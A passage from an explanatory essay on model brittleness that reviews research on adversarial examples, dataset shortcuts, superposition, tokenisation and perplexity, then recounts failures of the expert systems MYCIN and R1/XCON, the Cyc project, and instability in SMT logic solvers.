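The gradient's top choice did hardly better than a random token. The comparison is rough because the attack rejected replacements that didn't help, so it may have made fewer of them. Part of each rise also comes from the odd tokens themselves, which are improbable in any context. The gradient evidently helps shortlist candidate tokens, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of replacing one token with another.

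The linear account also has trouble explaining ordinary typos. They aren't chosen to line up with the model's weights, so their small effects should mostly cancel out. The account explains why a search succeeds where random noise fails, but some other mechanism is needed to explain why Brittlebench's random typos and extra spaces lowered every model's score.

### Patterns that predict well but that people don't notice

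Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they have learned real patterns in their data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the allowed limit, to minimize y·f(x). A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. A hypothetical example is a faint texture that appears in most photographs of cats and few of dogs, but that invisible changes to the pixels can add or remove. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a classifier for relying on the texture.

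To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. Assign each class a new one by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog is to become a frog.
3. Alter each dog photograph very slightly until the classifier labels it a frog. A person still sees a dog.
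4. Label the altered photograph "frog", and treat the other classes in the same way.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these photographs only.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

A classifier that had learned what people see would call the test dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Nothing visible in its training set linked pictures of frogs to the word "frog", so it must have learned the faint patterns that the attack had added to the dogs, and real frogs must have those patterns too. A classifier trained with the new classes assigned at random scored 63.3%, and one trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%.

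In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained useful. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, which suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data rather than the training method.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, tested whether the attack had also added faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier restricted to ten provably robust features scored 23.5% after training on the photographs with random new classes, so such traces explain some of that result. After training on the fixed-rule photographs, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so the objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

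*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten similar ones. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on these examples in the relabelling experiment scored 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs, so it had learned nothing useful from the changes. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black images from white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but the network had fitted the wrong labels so closely that changes of 0.01 flipped almost every answer.

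Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples hardly transfer between networks. This supports their explanation that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same patterns from the same kind of data.

Eric Wallace questioned whether the relabelling experiment needed the attack at all. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), a partly trained network labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels scored 49.7%. He concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but say the labels leak the features the first network uses, which is their own hypothesis. Nakkiran's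 photographs also carried labels from a trained network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Leakage alone therefore can't explain why the relabelling experiment works with some attacks and not with others.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features from ordinary classifiers are largely useless to networks trained in other ways, such as without labels. It therefore describes them as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds of adversarial example exist and treats "adversarial bugs" as weaknesses of one set of weights.

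These experiments depend on changes too small for anyone to see, and text has no real equivalent because readers can see every word swap. For text, the idea has to be that models rely on patterns that people see but know to disregard. Language researchers had reached that idea separately.

### Shortcuts in the training data

SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs built from image captions. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote sentences that followed from it, might be true, or contradicted it. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. Although the labels depend on both sentences, the classifier was right about two thirds of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. The crowd workers' habits that make this possible are known as annotation artefacts. "Nobody"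 was among the words most typical of contradictions, which probably explains many of the errors it caused when Wallace and colleagues put it in front of the second sentence as a trigger.

If a classifier can predict the labels from half of each input, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on complete pairs may not use it. HANS, a test set that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests whether models rely on one such shortcut, word overlap. In most training pairs where the second sentence uses only words from the first, the first implies the second. HANS includes pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". After training on a standard dataset of sentence pairs, BERT was almost always right when word overlap gave the correct answer, but it scored far below the 50% expected from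 guessing when overlap gave the wrong one.

McCoy and colleagues then added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's performance on the test improved greatly. This intervention shows that BERT could learn the distinction when its training data required it. A logic solver always preserves this distinction once someone has translated the sentences correctly, because Paid(actor, doctor) and Paid(doctor, actor) are different formulas even though they contain the same symbols.

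It is harder to show that current models rely on shortcuts, because they learn from an enormous range of text rather than one labelled dataset that researchers can search for artefacts. The evidence is mostly indirect. Gemma-2-9B's sensitivity to swapped option letters may reflect a learned preference for one letter, and the 2024 models that subtracted the five small kiwis may have learned to use whatever numbers a school problem contains. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has confirmed either by changing the training data. If the 2024 models did learn this habit, newer ones seem to have mostly lost it, since Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy barely fell when problems included clauses that an audit had accepted as irrelevant.

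### Features packed into shared directions

Another group of researchers looks for the weakness in how a network stores what it has learned. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's vectors. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ measure how strongly the feature is present. The layer's vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and the network reads feature j by taking a dot product:

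vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

If all the directions are at right angles, every product vⱼ·vᵢ is zero and the reading is exact. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions. A network that stores more features than this must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, because only a few features are present in any one input.

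An attacker can combine many small overlaps into a large change in a feature's reading. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.2. If an attack makes all 50 slightly present, at a strength of 0.1, the reading for j rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, as if j were fully present. This explanation applies the linear account's arithmetic inside the network and adds a reason why the weights point where they do.

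*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, though it leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the causal link in both directions, using networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. When they made features rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them together and generally became more vulnerable. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the networks packed fewer features together.

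In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's vectors from a small number of features. It rebuilt them more accurately in versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the vectors of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which could make them easier to rebuild however much their features overlap.

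Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran the most exact test of whether overlap between features causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after passing the input through a narrow layer. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped and attacks succeeded. The directions of the attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose training data had forced the same arrangement of features on them, and 5% of the time between networks that were free to differ.

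The link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a layer of adjustable width before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then compared how attacks changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps between classes in that layer. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on the wider network. Earlier layers might still contain overlaps that matter, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this analysis didn't recover the features inside them. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

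Language models typically have more tokens to score than dimensions to represent them, so the tokens' output directions can't all be perpendicular. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens using vectors of 4,096 dimensions. This makes the mechanism possible in language models, but neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues attacked one. Their attacks could also adjust every input separately, whereas swapping a token changes many features at once in a fixed combination.

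### How one typo changes the tokens

Tokenisation is a cause specific to text. Byte-pair encoding learns an ordered list of merges from a sample of text and applies them in that order to each new word. Suppose the list contains three merges: g + o gives "go", d + o gives "do", and do + g gives "dog".

| Typed word | Characters | Merges applied | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | d, o, g | d + o, then do + g | dog |
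| dogg | d, o, g, g | d + o, then do + g | dog, g |
| dgo | d, g, o | g + o | d, go |

Adding a letter to the end of "dog" leaves the token "dog" in place. Swapping its last two letters to make "dgo" removes that token, and the model receives the vectors for "d" and "go", a word about movement. These vectors don't encode that "dgo" and "dog" share three letters. A model can learn that certain fragments stand for a familiar word, since its training text contains misspellings, but it has to learn this separately for each common error or work it out from the context.

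The linear account doesn't explain why a typo can cause errors without lining up with the model's weights. It can do so because a typo that looks small on the page makes a large change to the model's input.

Chan and colleagues roughly measured that harm in GPT-2 by comparing the text it generated from clean and altered passages, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). When each character had a 5% chance of becoming a neighbouring key, which puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, the outputs differed by 0.51. Replacing 5% of words with random ones gave a difference of 0.21, and replacing 30% gave 0.57. A misspelt word therefore did about as much damage as a random word. However, harmless differences also raise the score. Replacing 30% of words with dictionary synonyms gave 0.42, though some of those synonyms were presumably poor.

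A better test compares models that process text in different units. In 2021, researchers at Google reported that ByT5, which processes raw bytes instead of tokens, handled noisy text much better than a comparable token-based model. This suggests that tokenization contributes to brittleness. The damage caused by decorative letters also supports this explanation, as does Agrawal and colleagues' success in having models repair garbled instructions before following them.

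Tokenisation can't explain sensitivity to paraphrases, swapped option letters or irrelevant sentences when the altered text consists of ordinary words in ordinary spelling. It probably matters less in larger models, since they have seen more misspellings, although typos still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 4 points in Brittlebench.

### Resemblance to training text

A broader proposal is that models do best on text like the text they learned from, and that edits do harm by making a question less familiar. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

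perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models did arithmetic better on prompts that were better represented in their training data. In 2023, Hila Gonen and colleagues found that models performed worse on prompts with higher perplexity. Perplexity is higher for unfamiliar text, and if a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

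Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether unfamiliar wording affects only a model's answers or also how it represents facts internally. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation, negation, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each altered set to separate true statements from false ones using the language model's internal vectors. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

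The probes scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as perplexity rose, as they did with the other models and datasets. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set, so the decline can't be due to probes trained only on unaltered text. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a correct benchmark answer doesn't show that the model's knowledge of the fact is robust to rewording.

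Perplexity explains less than the title suggests. Translation into French or Spanish barely changed perplexity but sharply lowered the probe's score. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the score of one type of probe. The topics with the lowest perplexity were not the most robust, which counts against the idea that familiarity protects knowledge. US history, for example, started out more familiar than electrical engineering but deteriorated faster. The link between perplexity and score is clearest for typos and changes to punctuation and word order, but heavier noise of that kind also makes a statement harder to read. A typo that garbles a name might remove information the probe needs, which would lower its score whether or not familiarity matters.

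The results on model size are equally hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, had the steepest decline, but when the researchers asked the models directly whether a statement was true, larger models declined slightly less. The 70B model's internal vectors have twice as many dimensions as the 8B model's, so a probe trained on the same number of statements may overfit more easily.

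In a test closer to everyday use, Cao and colleagues also found that perplexity could not predict which of several fluent wordings a model would handle worst. The two results are compatible if perplexity mainly tracks how garbled a text is. It would then be little help in predicting which of several well-written questions a model will get wrong.

### Measurements inside language models

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts involved in brittleness. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that a small share of parameters and input dimensions accounts for a disproportionate part of it. Their measure, FI, is based on tiny changes to some part of the model or its input. It is the largest ratio of the resulting change in the log-probability of the model's chosen answer to the change in its whole set of answer probabilities. The formula is FI = gᵀG⁻¹g,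 where g is the gradient of the negative log-probability and G is a matrix that measures distances between sets of probabilities. Unlike a simple gradient, FI doesn't depend on the units used for the parameters.

In the study's preprint, Dai and colleagues removed parameters from Qwen2 by setting them to zero, then tested it on geography questions. Removing the 1% with the highest FI pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, while removing a random 5% made little difference. The contrast was smaller when models had to follow written instructions. After removal of 6% of Llama2-13B's parameters, the overlap score between its new and original answers was 0.52 when the parameters were chosen by FI and 0.59 when they were chosen at random.

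This shows that some parameters matter far more than others, but not that they make the model sensitive to typos. The preprint's test on text inputs is more relevant, but its results are weak. Dai and colleagues altered the most sensitive 0.1% of dimensions in the first token's vector, which is only one or two numbers in models this small. The two larger models then scored between about 20% and 28%, where guessing would give 25%. The comparison includes no score for the unaltered prompts, so we can't tell how much the alteration affected accuracy.

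The parts of a model that an edit disturbs most are a poor guide to the parts responsible for the error. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) gave models mathematics problems with typos and similar noise and measured how far the noise moved each layer's vectors. It also used activation patching, which replaces a layer's disturbed vectors with those from the clean problem, to see whether the right answer returned. The two measurements peaked at different layers. In the models with the clearest patching results, patching tended to help least at the layers whose vectors moved most.

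Patching helped in early layers, which would fit a failure to recognise misspelt words that then affects later layers. But small repair modules placed in those early layers also disrupted the model's work on clean problems, and the paper recommends putting them in the deepest layers instead. The best place to correct an error may therefore not be where it starts.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) also separates the size of an internal change from its effect on the answer, and finds that the direction of the change carries information about that effect. It cautions that patching has limits too, because inserting one vector into a model's computation restores only one part of it, while editing the text alters everything that follows the edit.

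Chan and colleagues tried to identify the components involved in GPT-2 by patching its 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, one at a time. Patching heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to produced the most recovery. After allowing for each head's layer and strength, the rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for randomly replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones. Each patch is an intervention, but the link to copying is a correlation, since copying heads may differ from the others in some other way. The result doesn't cover typos, because patching needs the clean and altered texts to have the same number of tokens, and typos usually change that number.

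### Which explanations compete and which combine

The clearest disagreement is over whether the weakness comes from the data or from how networks store features. Suppose a network had a separate direction for every feature but learned from photographs that contain faint, useful patterns. It should still be easy to attack if Ilyas and colleagues are right, but much harder if superposition is the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues' small networks became immune when they had enough dimensions, but the task contained no faint patterns to exploit, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Their full-width image classifier remained open to attack, which counts against overlap in the final layer as the only cause.

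Other proposals are compatible with each other. The superposition and linear accounts both rely on small effects adding up. Non-robust features and shortcuts are both patterns that raise training accuracy but that a person wouldn't use. They differ mainly in whether a person can see them. Ordinary typo tests can't separate the effects of tokenisation and unfamiliarity, because a word broken up by a typo is also an improbable sequence of tokens. Separating them would take edits that change one without the other, such as rare but correctly spelt phrasing, which makes a text less familiar but leaves its words intact.

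The strongest evidence for these causes is not always the most relevant to current language models. In the experiments with relabelled photographs, added HANS sentences and adjustable toy networks, researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change, but they were testing image classifiers, BERT and very small networks. For larger language models, the link between perplexity and accuracy is a correlation, and the case for superposition as a cause of errors so far rests on an analogy with other networks. The evidence for tokenisation is stronger, because researchers can change how a model reads text or repair the spelling and watch the errors decrease. However, tokenisation is the narrowest of the explanations, and the failures it explains are the most similar to those of a rule base that has no entry for "dgo".

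## Recorded failures of expert systems

Much of what is known about how rule bases fail comes from people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s or set out to expose their weaknesses. Two systems are especially well documented. MYCIN, a Stanford program, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. R1, later renamed XCON, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

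### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version of MYCIN with 200 if-then rules, a number that grew to almost 500 by 1978. Every fact carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Every rule carried one too, set by a medical expert. Two of the rules, slightly shortened, are:

- If the organism is gram-positive, round, and grows in chains, it is a streptococcus (0.7).
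- If the culture came from the throat and the organism is a streptococcus, its subtype is not group D (0.8).

Suppose MYCIN needs to know the subtype. It chains backwards from that goal:

1. It finds the group D rule, which requires the site of the culture and the identity of the organism.
2. It asks the doctor for both. The doctor enters "throat" but doesn't know the organism, so MYCIN looks for rules that identify organisms and finds the streptococcus rule.
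3. It asks about stain, shape and growth. The doctor is certain of the first two and gives "chains" a certainty of 0.8.
4. A set of conditions is only as certain as its weakest member, here 0.8. Multiplying by the rule's own 0.7 gives a certainty of 0.56 for streptococcus.
5. The weakest condition of the group D rule is now 0.56, and 0.56 × 0.8 gives about 0.45 that the subtype is not group D.

If another rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two certainties X and Y as X + Y(1 − X). A second rule with a certainty of 0.5 would raise the certainty of streptococcus from 0.56 to 0.78.

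MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or less, so a small change in the input can determine whether a rule applies. If a doctor enters "chains" with a certainty of 0.3, streptococcus gets 0.21 and the group D rule applies, but at 0.25 streptococcus gets only 0.175 and the rule doesn't apply. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing account of the project by MYCIN's builders, says they added the threshold to reduce the number of questions. It also reports that MYCIN's rules didn't depend on precise certainty factors, and that overlapping rules helped compensate for missing or mistaken evidence.

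Typos were less of a threat to MYCIN than the "dgo" example might suggest. If an answer matched none of the expected ones, the program tried a dictionary of synonyms and then a spelling corrector, which displayed its guess. If both failed, the program listed some acceptable answers and asked again.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

The best-known MYCIN failure occurs with correctly typed input. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

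According to Shortliffe, MYCIN chose candidate drugs only by the identity of the organism, then checked for problems such as allergies. It could not represent illness or death and did not predict the effects of a treatment, so it could not recognize that the patient needed fluids.

A symbolic system can fail even when it returns an answer and reports no error. MYCIN gave a confident, specific and dangerously incomplete answer, as language models often do.

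McCarthy himself defended MYCIN on the grounds that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. Some of the experts he consulted disagreed, and thought a program that couldn't detect its own limits was suitable only for experiments. The case shows what MYCIN would recommend, but not that a patient would have been harmed. Cholera was also not among the infections MYCIN was built to handle.

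MYCIN performed well on meningitis. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases chosen by a physician who didn't know how the program worked. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed for all ten. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program.

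| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN was also one of five prescribers that never failed to cover a treatable pathogen. The study is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, too small to be good evidence that it beat them. Several of the paper's authors had helped build MYCIN, though blinding limited how much this could have affected the results. Because every patient had meningitis, MYCIN could score well in this study and still give the cholera answer.

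### Missing facts and unstated exceptions

MYCIN gave the cholera answer because it lacked the fact that cholera patients urgently need fluids. A missing fact can also produce a refusal. Researchers understood *Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy reports that the program answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". Refusing is the safer failure. MYCIN compared each organism's name with a stored list, so it could detect a name that wasn't there, but it had no list of the considerations a treatment had to cover.

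MYCIN's builders also report that McCarthy "maliciously" told the program that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and it accepted this. MYCIN had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but apparently nobody had thought to connect pregnancy with the sites a culture can come from.

Other failures come from rules that are right in ordinary cases but have exceptions nobody wrote down. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, illustrates this with a birdcage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, because birds fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer complains that it was wasted on a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had mentioned that the bird was a penguin. People expect each other to mention only abnormal circumstances.

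McCarthy's formal version of this habit is circumscription, which assumes that a property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. For example, engineers can write that every bird flies unless it is abnormal, and then keep the set of abnormal things as small as possible. This gives the same answers about Tweety as the earlier rule that named penguins, but engineers can add ostriches or any other exception without rewriting the rule, though someone still has to state each exception.

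*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes a problem with R1, which added any parts that an order lacked. In July 1980 a manager at a DEC factory said this made the program less helpful. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could while it asked the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams for those orders included parts that nobody had bought, so the technicians couldn't build from them. McDermott writes that the complaint came as a shock, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for developing R1. The fix, which took less than a month of one person's time, was to have R1 configure such orders a second time and leave out the components that lacked something they needed.

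R1's prototype could configure simple orders with about 250 rules, and five months later it had about 750. McDermott estimated that handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

### Facts the user could not enter

Sometimes the user has a fact the program needs, but the program has no way to accept it. R1 originally accepted no information about the customer's premises. It laid out the cabinets in a straight line, as if the room were indefinitely long, so it couldn't determine the exact lengths of some cables. Correcting this required a new way to describe rooms and about 100 more rules.

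MYCIN's users could only answer its questions, usually 50 or 60 of them, in single words or stock phrases. A doctor who had noticed something important could not enter it until the program prompted for it. MYCIN's builders experimented with software that read written case descriptions. The facts it extracted were largely correct, but it missed many. Language models have an advantage here because a user can tell them anything that can be put into words, but their responses also depend on the wording.

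### Rules that get in each other's way

MYCIN's certainty factors worked only while few rules applied to any one conclusion. Its builders warn that with more rules, many small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis towards 0.99. Under the combining formula, thirteen rules worth only 0.3 each give 1 − 0.7¹³, or about 0.99. Even if each rule were reasonable by itself, the program would be unable to tell a likely organism from an unlikely one.

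R1 tested all its rules at every step, and when a general rule and a more specific one both matched, it applied the specific one. A new special case could therefore override an old rule without anyone editing the old rule. This made R1 easy to extend at first. McDermott reports that two large extensions in 1980 required virtually no change to existing rules. But it also meant that nobody could tell what a rule would do by reading that rule alone, and the rule base kept growing. *R1 and Beyond* (Polit, 1984) and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) give later rule counts.

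| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980 (after a rewrite) | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

In the 1980 rewrite, the team cut about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategy.

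By 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or about a dozen every working day. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and reported that DEC's engineers needed about a year and much outside help before they could take over the maintenance. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON went into use was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

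According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still configured computers satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for XCON's successor. XCON was brittle in the older sense, since McCarthy's definition includes being difficult to extend beyond what the designers had in mind.

### Known causes, unknown rates

These accounts explain failures much better than they count them. MYCIN kept a record of the rules it used. A user could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, then ask how the program had established a fact. An expert could then correct the faulty rule and run the case again. DEC's specialists did much the same when they checked R1 on 50 orders, in batches of ten. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and reran the incorrect orders with the next batch. Researchers who patch a language model's internal vectors have no equally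 direct way to find and correct a fault.

However, a trace lists only the rules the program used, and the cholera answer went wrong because a rule was missing. Following the trace would presumably lead to a rule that recommends tetracycline for cholera bacteria, which is sound advice for treating the infection. To notice the omission, a reader would already have to know that cholera patients need fluids.

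McCarthy's examples cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because he chose inputs to expose weaknesses, much as an automated attack does. MYCIN's builders intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, so there was no clinical use from which to estimate a rate either.

The records for R1 come closer to giving a failure rate. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at DEC had expected the program to get at least 90% right. The causes divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If the split was even, incorrect or missing rules caused problems in about 16% of orders, and the reports on about 8% were mistaken. The true error rate could be higher, since staff could report only the errors they noticed.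 McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders, which is also why its 50-order test had been too reassuring.

### Cyc, the proposed remedy

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to remedy the failures of expert systems by spending the following decade writing down, by hand, the facts that everybody knows. They argued that people fall back on more and more general knowledge when their specialised knowledge fails them, and that expert systems have none to fall back on. Cyc was to hold the kind of facts found in an encyclopedia, together with the common sense that readers need to understand one, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

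Cyc was also meant to reason by analogy. For example, it might match medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical equivalent, it could propose one and substitute most of the medical terms itself.

Lenat and colleagues expected their knowledge base to become easier to extend as it grew, because an engineer adding a fact could usually copy a similar entry and edit the differences, and the copy would be more likely to fit with the existing entries. XCON's maintainers were finding that their work got harder as the system grew. The projects had different jobs, though, and much of XCON's trouble came from a product range that kept changing, while common sense changes slowly.

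After five years the team published a progress review, *Cyc*, which put the intended size at around 100 million axioms. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, the knowledge base held roughly 25 million rules and assertions, about a quarter of that target. The real test, though, is whether a program that can draw on Cyc copes better with situations its builders didn't foresee. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Cyc's knowledge would have been enough to save the cholera patient.

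## Measured instability in logic solvers

MYCIN and R1 failed mainly on cases that their rules didn't cover. Logic solvers have a weakness that looks more like that of language models. A solver can prove a statement and then fail to prove it again after someone renames a symbol or reorders the premises. Researchers call this instability. Since 2023 they have measured it much as they measure brittleness in language models, by rewriting a problem without changing its meaning and running the solver again.

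### What an SMT solver does

Most of the measurements concern satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver takes a query, which is a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and other data, and checks whether they can all be true at once. It returns "sat" if they can and "unsat" if it has proved that they can't. Engineers use these solvers to verify programs. A verification language such as Dafny translates "this program can violate its specification" into formulas, so "unsat" means that the program meets its specification.

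Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate the method with three conditions: x < 0, y < 0, and either x + y > 0 or x · y < 0. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, handles them as follows:

1. The first two conditions offer no choice, so the solver marks both as true.
2. The third offers a choice. The solver guesses that x + y > 0.
3. Its arithmetic component rejects the guess, because two negative numbers can't have a positive sum.
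4. The solver goes back and takes the only remaining option, x · y < 0.
5. The arithmetic component rejects that too, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. No options remain, so the answer is "unsat".

This query has one choice, but a query with 50 independent two-way choices has more than a quadrillion combinations. Solvers therefore need heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try first. Formulas that begin "for every x" are harder, since each stands for infinitely many instances. Z3 usually creates an instance only when a term in the query matches a pattern called a trigger. No procedure can settle every query of this kind, so engineers limit the solver's time and the length of its chains of instances. A solver that reaches a limit times out or returns "unknown".

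### A query renamed and reordered

A small query, adapted from one that Cebeci and colleagues analysed, has two statements:

1. A(0) or B(0) is true.
2. For every x, B(x) and A(x) are both false. (The trigger is A(x).)

Substituting 0 for x shows that the statements contradict each other. Z3 must create the same instance to find the contradiction, but it does so only if A(0) matters in the case it is checking. Z3 saves work by ignoring terms that make no difference, and once B(0) is true, the first statement holds whether or not A(0) is true.

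A solver might start by guessing that one of the two options is true. If it picks A(0), the term matches the trigger, so the solver creates the instance, which rules out both options, and returns "unsat". If it picks B(0), it ignores A(0), never creates the instance, and returns "unknown".

Now suppose the solver tries options in alphabetical order. It picks A(0) and finds the proof. If a programmer renames A to C throughout, the solver picks B(0) and does not find the proof. Renaming does not affect a solver that starts with whichever symbol appears first in the query, but that solver fails if the two statements are swapped, because the second one mentions B first. The two statements remain contradictory after either edit, and the edits change only whether the solver finds the contradiction.

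Real solvers' results can depend on the names and order in their input. Z3 sorts the options in an "or" by an order that depends on names, and *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers typically break ties by input order. When Cebeci and colleagues made Z3 choose the order at random on their version of the query, half the possible orders led to "unsat" and half to "unknown". They also describe a query from Dafny that succeeded with every random seed, then failed with every seed after Dafny standardised the names.

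### How often it happens

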